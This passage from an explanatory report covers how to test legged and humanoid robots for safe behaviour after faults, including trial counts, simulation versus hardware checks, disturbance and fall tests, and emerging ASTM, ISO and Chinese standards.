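1 fault per 1,000 hours × 1 harmful result per 1,000 faults = 1 harmful result per million hours

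This shortcut needs a reliable figure for how often faults occur, and the injected faults have to resemble real ones in kind and proportion. It also leaves out harm a robot does while every part is working.

Redundancy can further reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a fault injures someone only if the robot fails to kneel properly and a separate system also fails to keep people at a distance. About 300 trials without a failure can show that kneeling fails less than 1% of the time, and 30 can show that the separation fails less than 10% of the time. Multiplying these limits gives the same limit of 1 in 1,000 with 330 trials instead of 3,000, though confidence that both limits hold falls to about 90%. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A frozen camera could make the robot kneel and also hide a worker from the system that keeps people away, so some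 trials have to test both together.

Design evidence covers the parts that engineers can analyse. They can use known component failure rates to calculate how often a relay will stick, and prove that a simple program always sends the kneel command within 50 milliseconds. Makers can therefore justify a performance level for a stop circuit without centuries of testing. Trials are still needed for the movement itself, which depends on a trained policy, a damaged body and the floor.

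### Simulated and real damage

A simulator can supply millions of trials, but the 3/n rule then gives an upper bound only on the rate of harm in the simulator. Jäger and colleagues' pavement robot completed 4,000 simulated runs without a failure, which puts its failure rate in simulation below 0.1%. At the same setting, the real robot repeatedly broke its safety limit, a problem that more simulated runs would not have revealed.

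That robot's body was intact. Damage probably widens the gap between simulation and reality, because developers adjust their simulators to match a healthy machine. A dead motor in a simulator may produce no torque, but on a real robot the gears still drag, a broken tooth may jam the joint once per turn, and the fault may cut off a position sensor that shares the motor's cable. FailBench changes physical properties such as motor strength and the range of a joint, which is more realistic than adding noise to commands. However, Nguyen and colleagues checked their predictions against more simulation rather than a broken robot, and Tian and colleagues also worked entirely in simulation.

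Simulation can exaggerate danger too, as it may have done for the joint movements of Suh and colleagues' arm with a frozen camera.

The best way to check the simulation is to repeat a sample of its cases on hardware, perhaps 50 spread across the campaign, and compare each measure. If the simulated robot travels 0.6 metres after a fault and the real one travels 0.9, the people laying out the workplace should use 0.9 and distrust the simulated distances for cases that nobody repeated. A padded dummy with force sensors can stand in for the worker.

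Unplugging a motor is closer to a real failure than switching it off in software, which leaves its sensor and wiring intact. To test the effects of bent shins and worn gears, makers could fit robots with damaged parts that customers have returned. An overhead harness protects an expensive robot but changes how the robot falls, so engineers have to run at least some trials without it.

### Tests for legged robots

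Prather and Keller sketch six tests for a humanoid that picks up, carries and puts down loads. Testers would push the robot while it stands, make it walk over uneven ground, load it, have it handle objects, have it interact physically with a person, and make it fall. The fall-recovery test measures how often and how quickly the robot reaches a safe state, such as upright or curled up, how hard it hits the ground, and what pose it ends in.

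That test comes closest to what a fault table needs, but it unbalances a healthy robot that still has all its motors. A version for damaged robots would disable a motor first. Prather and Keller suggest that safety standards could set pass marks for such tests, with stricter ones for robots used around the public. They also accept that nobody can write a test for every combination of task and surroundings, and that no one has proven that a good score predicts good performance in real work.

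A standard push would help, because a tester never shoves a robot in quite the same way twice. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing human pushes and kicks with a machine that strikes the robot along a straight line. Weng is also the contact for a project at ASTM, an American standards organisation. The project began in June 2023, according to ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), and ASTM announced it as a way to measure whether a robot can keep walking without falling over. Progress has been slow. In September 2025 the project was the only item listed under ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems*, which had no finished standards, and in February 2026 ASTM's entry for it still showed no ballot.

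One way to test behaviour after a fault is to push a robot that is already impaired and measure how often it recovers. *From Disturbance to Recoverability* (von Mallinckrodt, 2026) describes a plan to do this in simulation with a small two-legged robot. The robot will face 13 strengths of disturbance in 8 directions, or 104 combinations, and the test will measure how often it returns to quiet standing without a fall. The same combinations will then be repeated with a changed motor voltage, a different floor friction or a different load. There are no results yet. Showing a fall rate below 1% for every combination would require 31,200 trials without a fall in each condition.

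On 24 July 2026, ISO approved ISO 18646-5, a standard for measuring how well legged robots move (ISO, 2026). 经济日报's *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, quotes Qiao Bo, who led the drafting group, as saying that companies used to test in their own ways and got figures that did not match. The World Humanoid Robot Games have already used the new methods for scoring, and a Chinese certification scheme has adopted some of the measures. But ISO states that the standard is not meant for verifying safety requirements, so even if a robot does well in these tests, its maker still has to show that it fails safely.

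China has also published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. One of them specifies a simulation platform where different companies can test their robots in the same scenes. According to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), the standards set a 90% success rate for grasping rigid objects with one arm and recommend a speed of at most 0.5 metres per second near people. A maker could meet both figures without testing a damaged robot. The speed limit would still help after a fault, since a slower robot is easier to stop and less likely to topple.

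### When nothing has broken

Tests that only break parts will miss the hazards covered by ISO 21448, which arise while every part works as designed. For example, a camera may work perfectly while low sunlight prevents the network that interprets its images from detecting a worker.

The response to a fault can be inadequate in the same way. Suppose the warehouse robot correctly detects its dead knee motor and sinks onto the good leg as designed, but the floor is wet, so its foot slips and it falls. The motor failure started the sequence, and a response that is sound on dry floors led to the fall. Engineers can find such combinations only if the list of surroundings includes wet floors, glare, loose packaging, crowds and similar conditions. Near misses in ordinary operation can suggest more settings to test, but each one adds 3,000 cases to the original campaign.

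Repeating the test in the same conditions without a fault shows how much the fault contributes to failures. If the robot slips in 5% of its attempts to kneel on a wet floor when its camera works and in 6% when the camera has failed, a better camera will do little for its safety, and the robot needs better feet or a drier floor instead.
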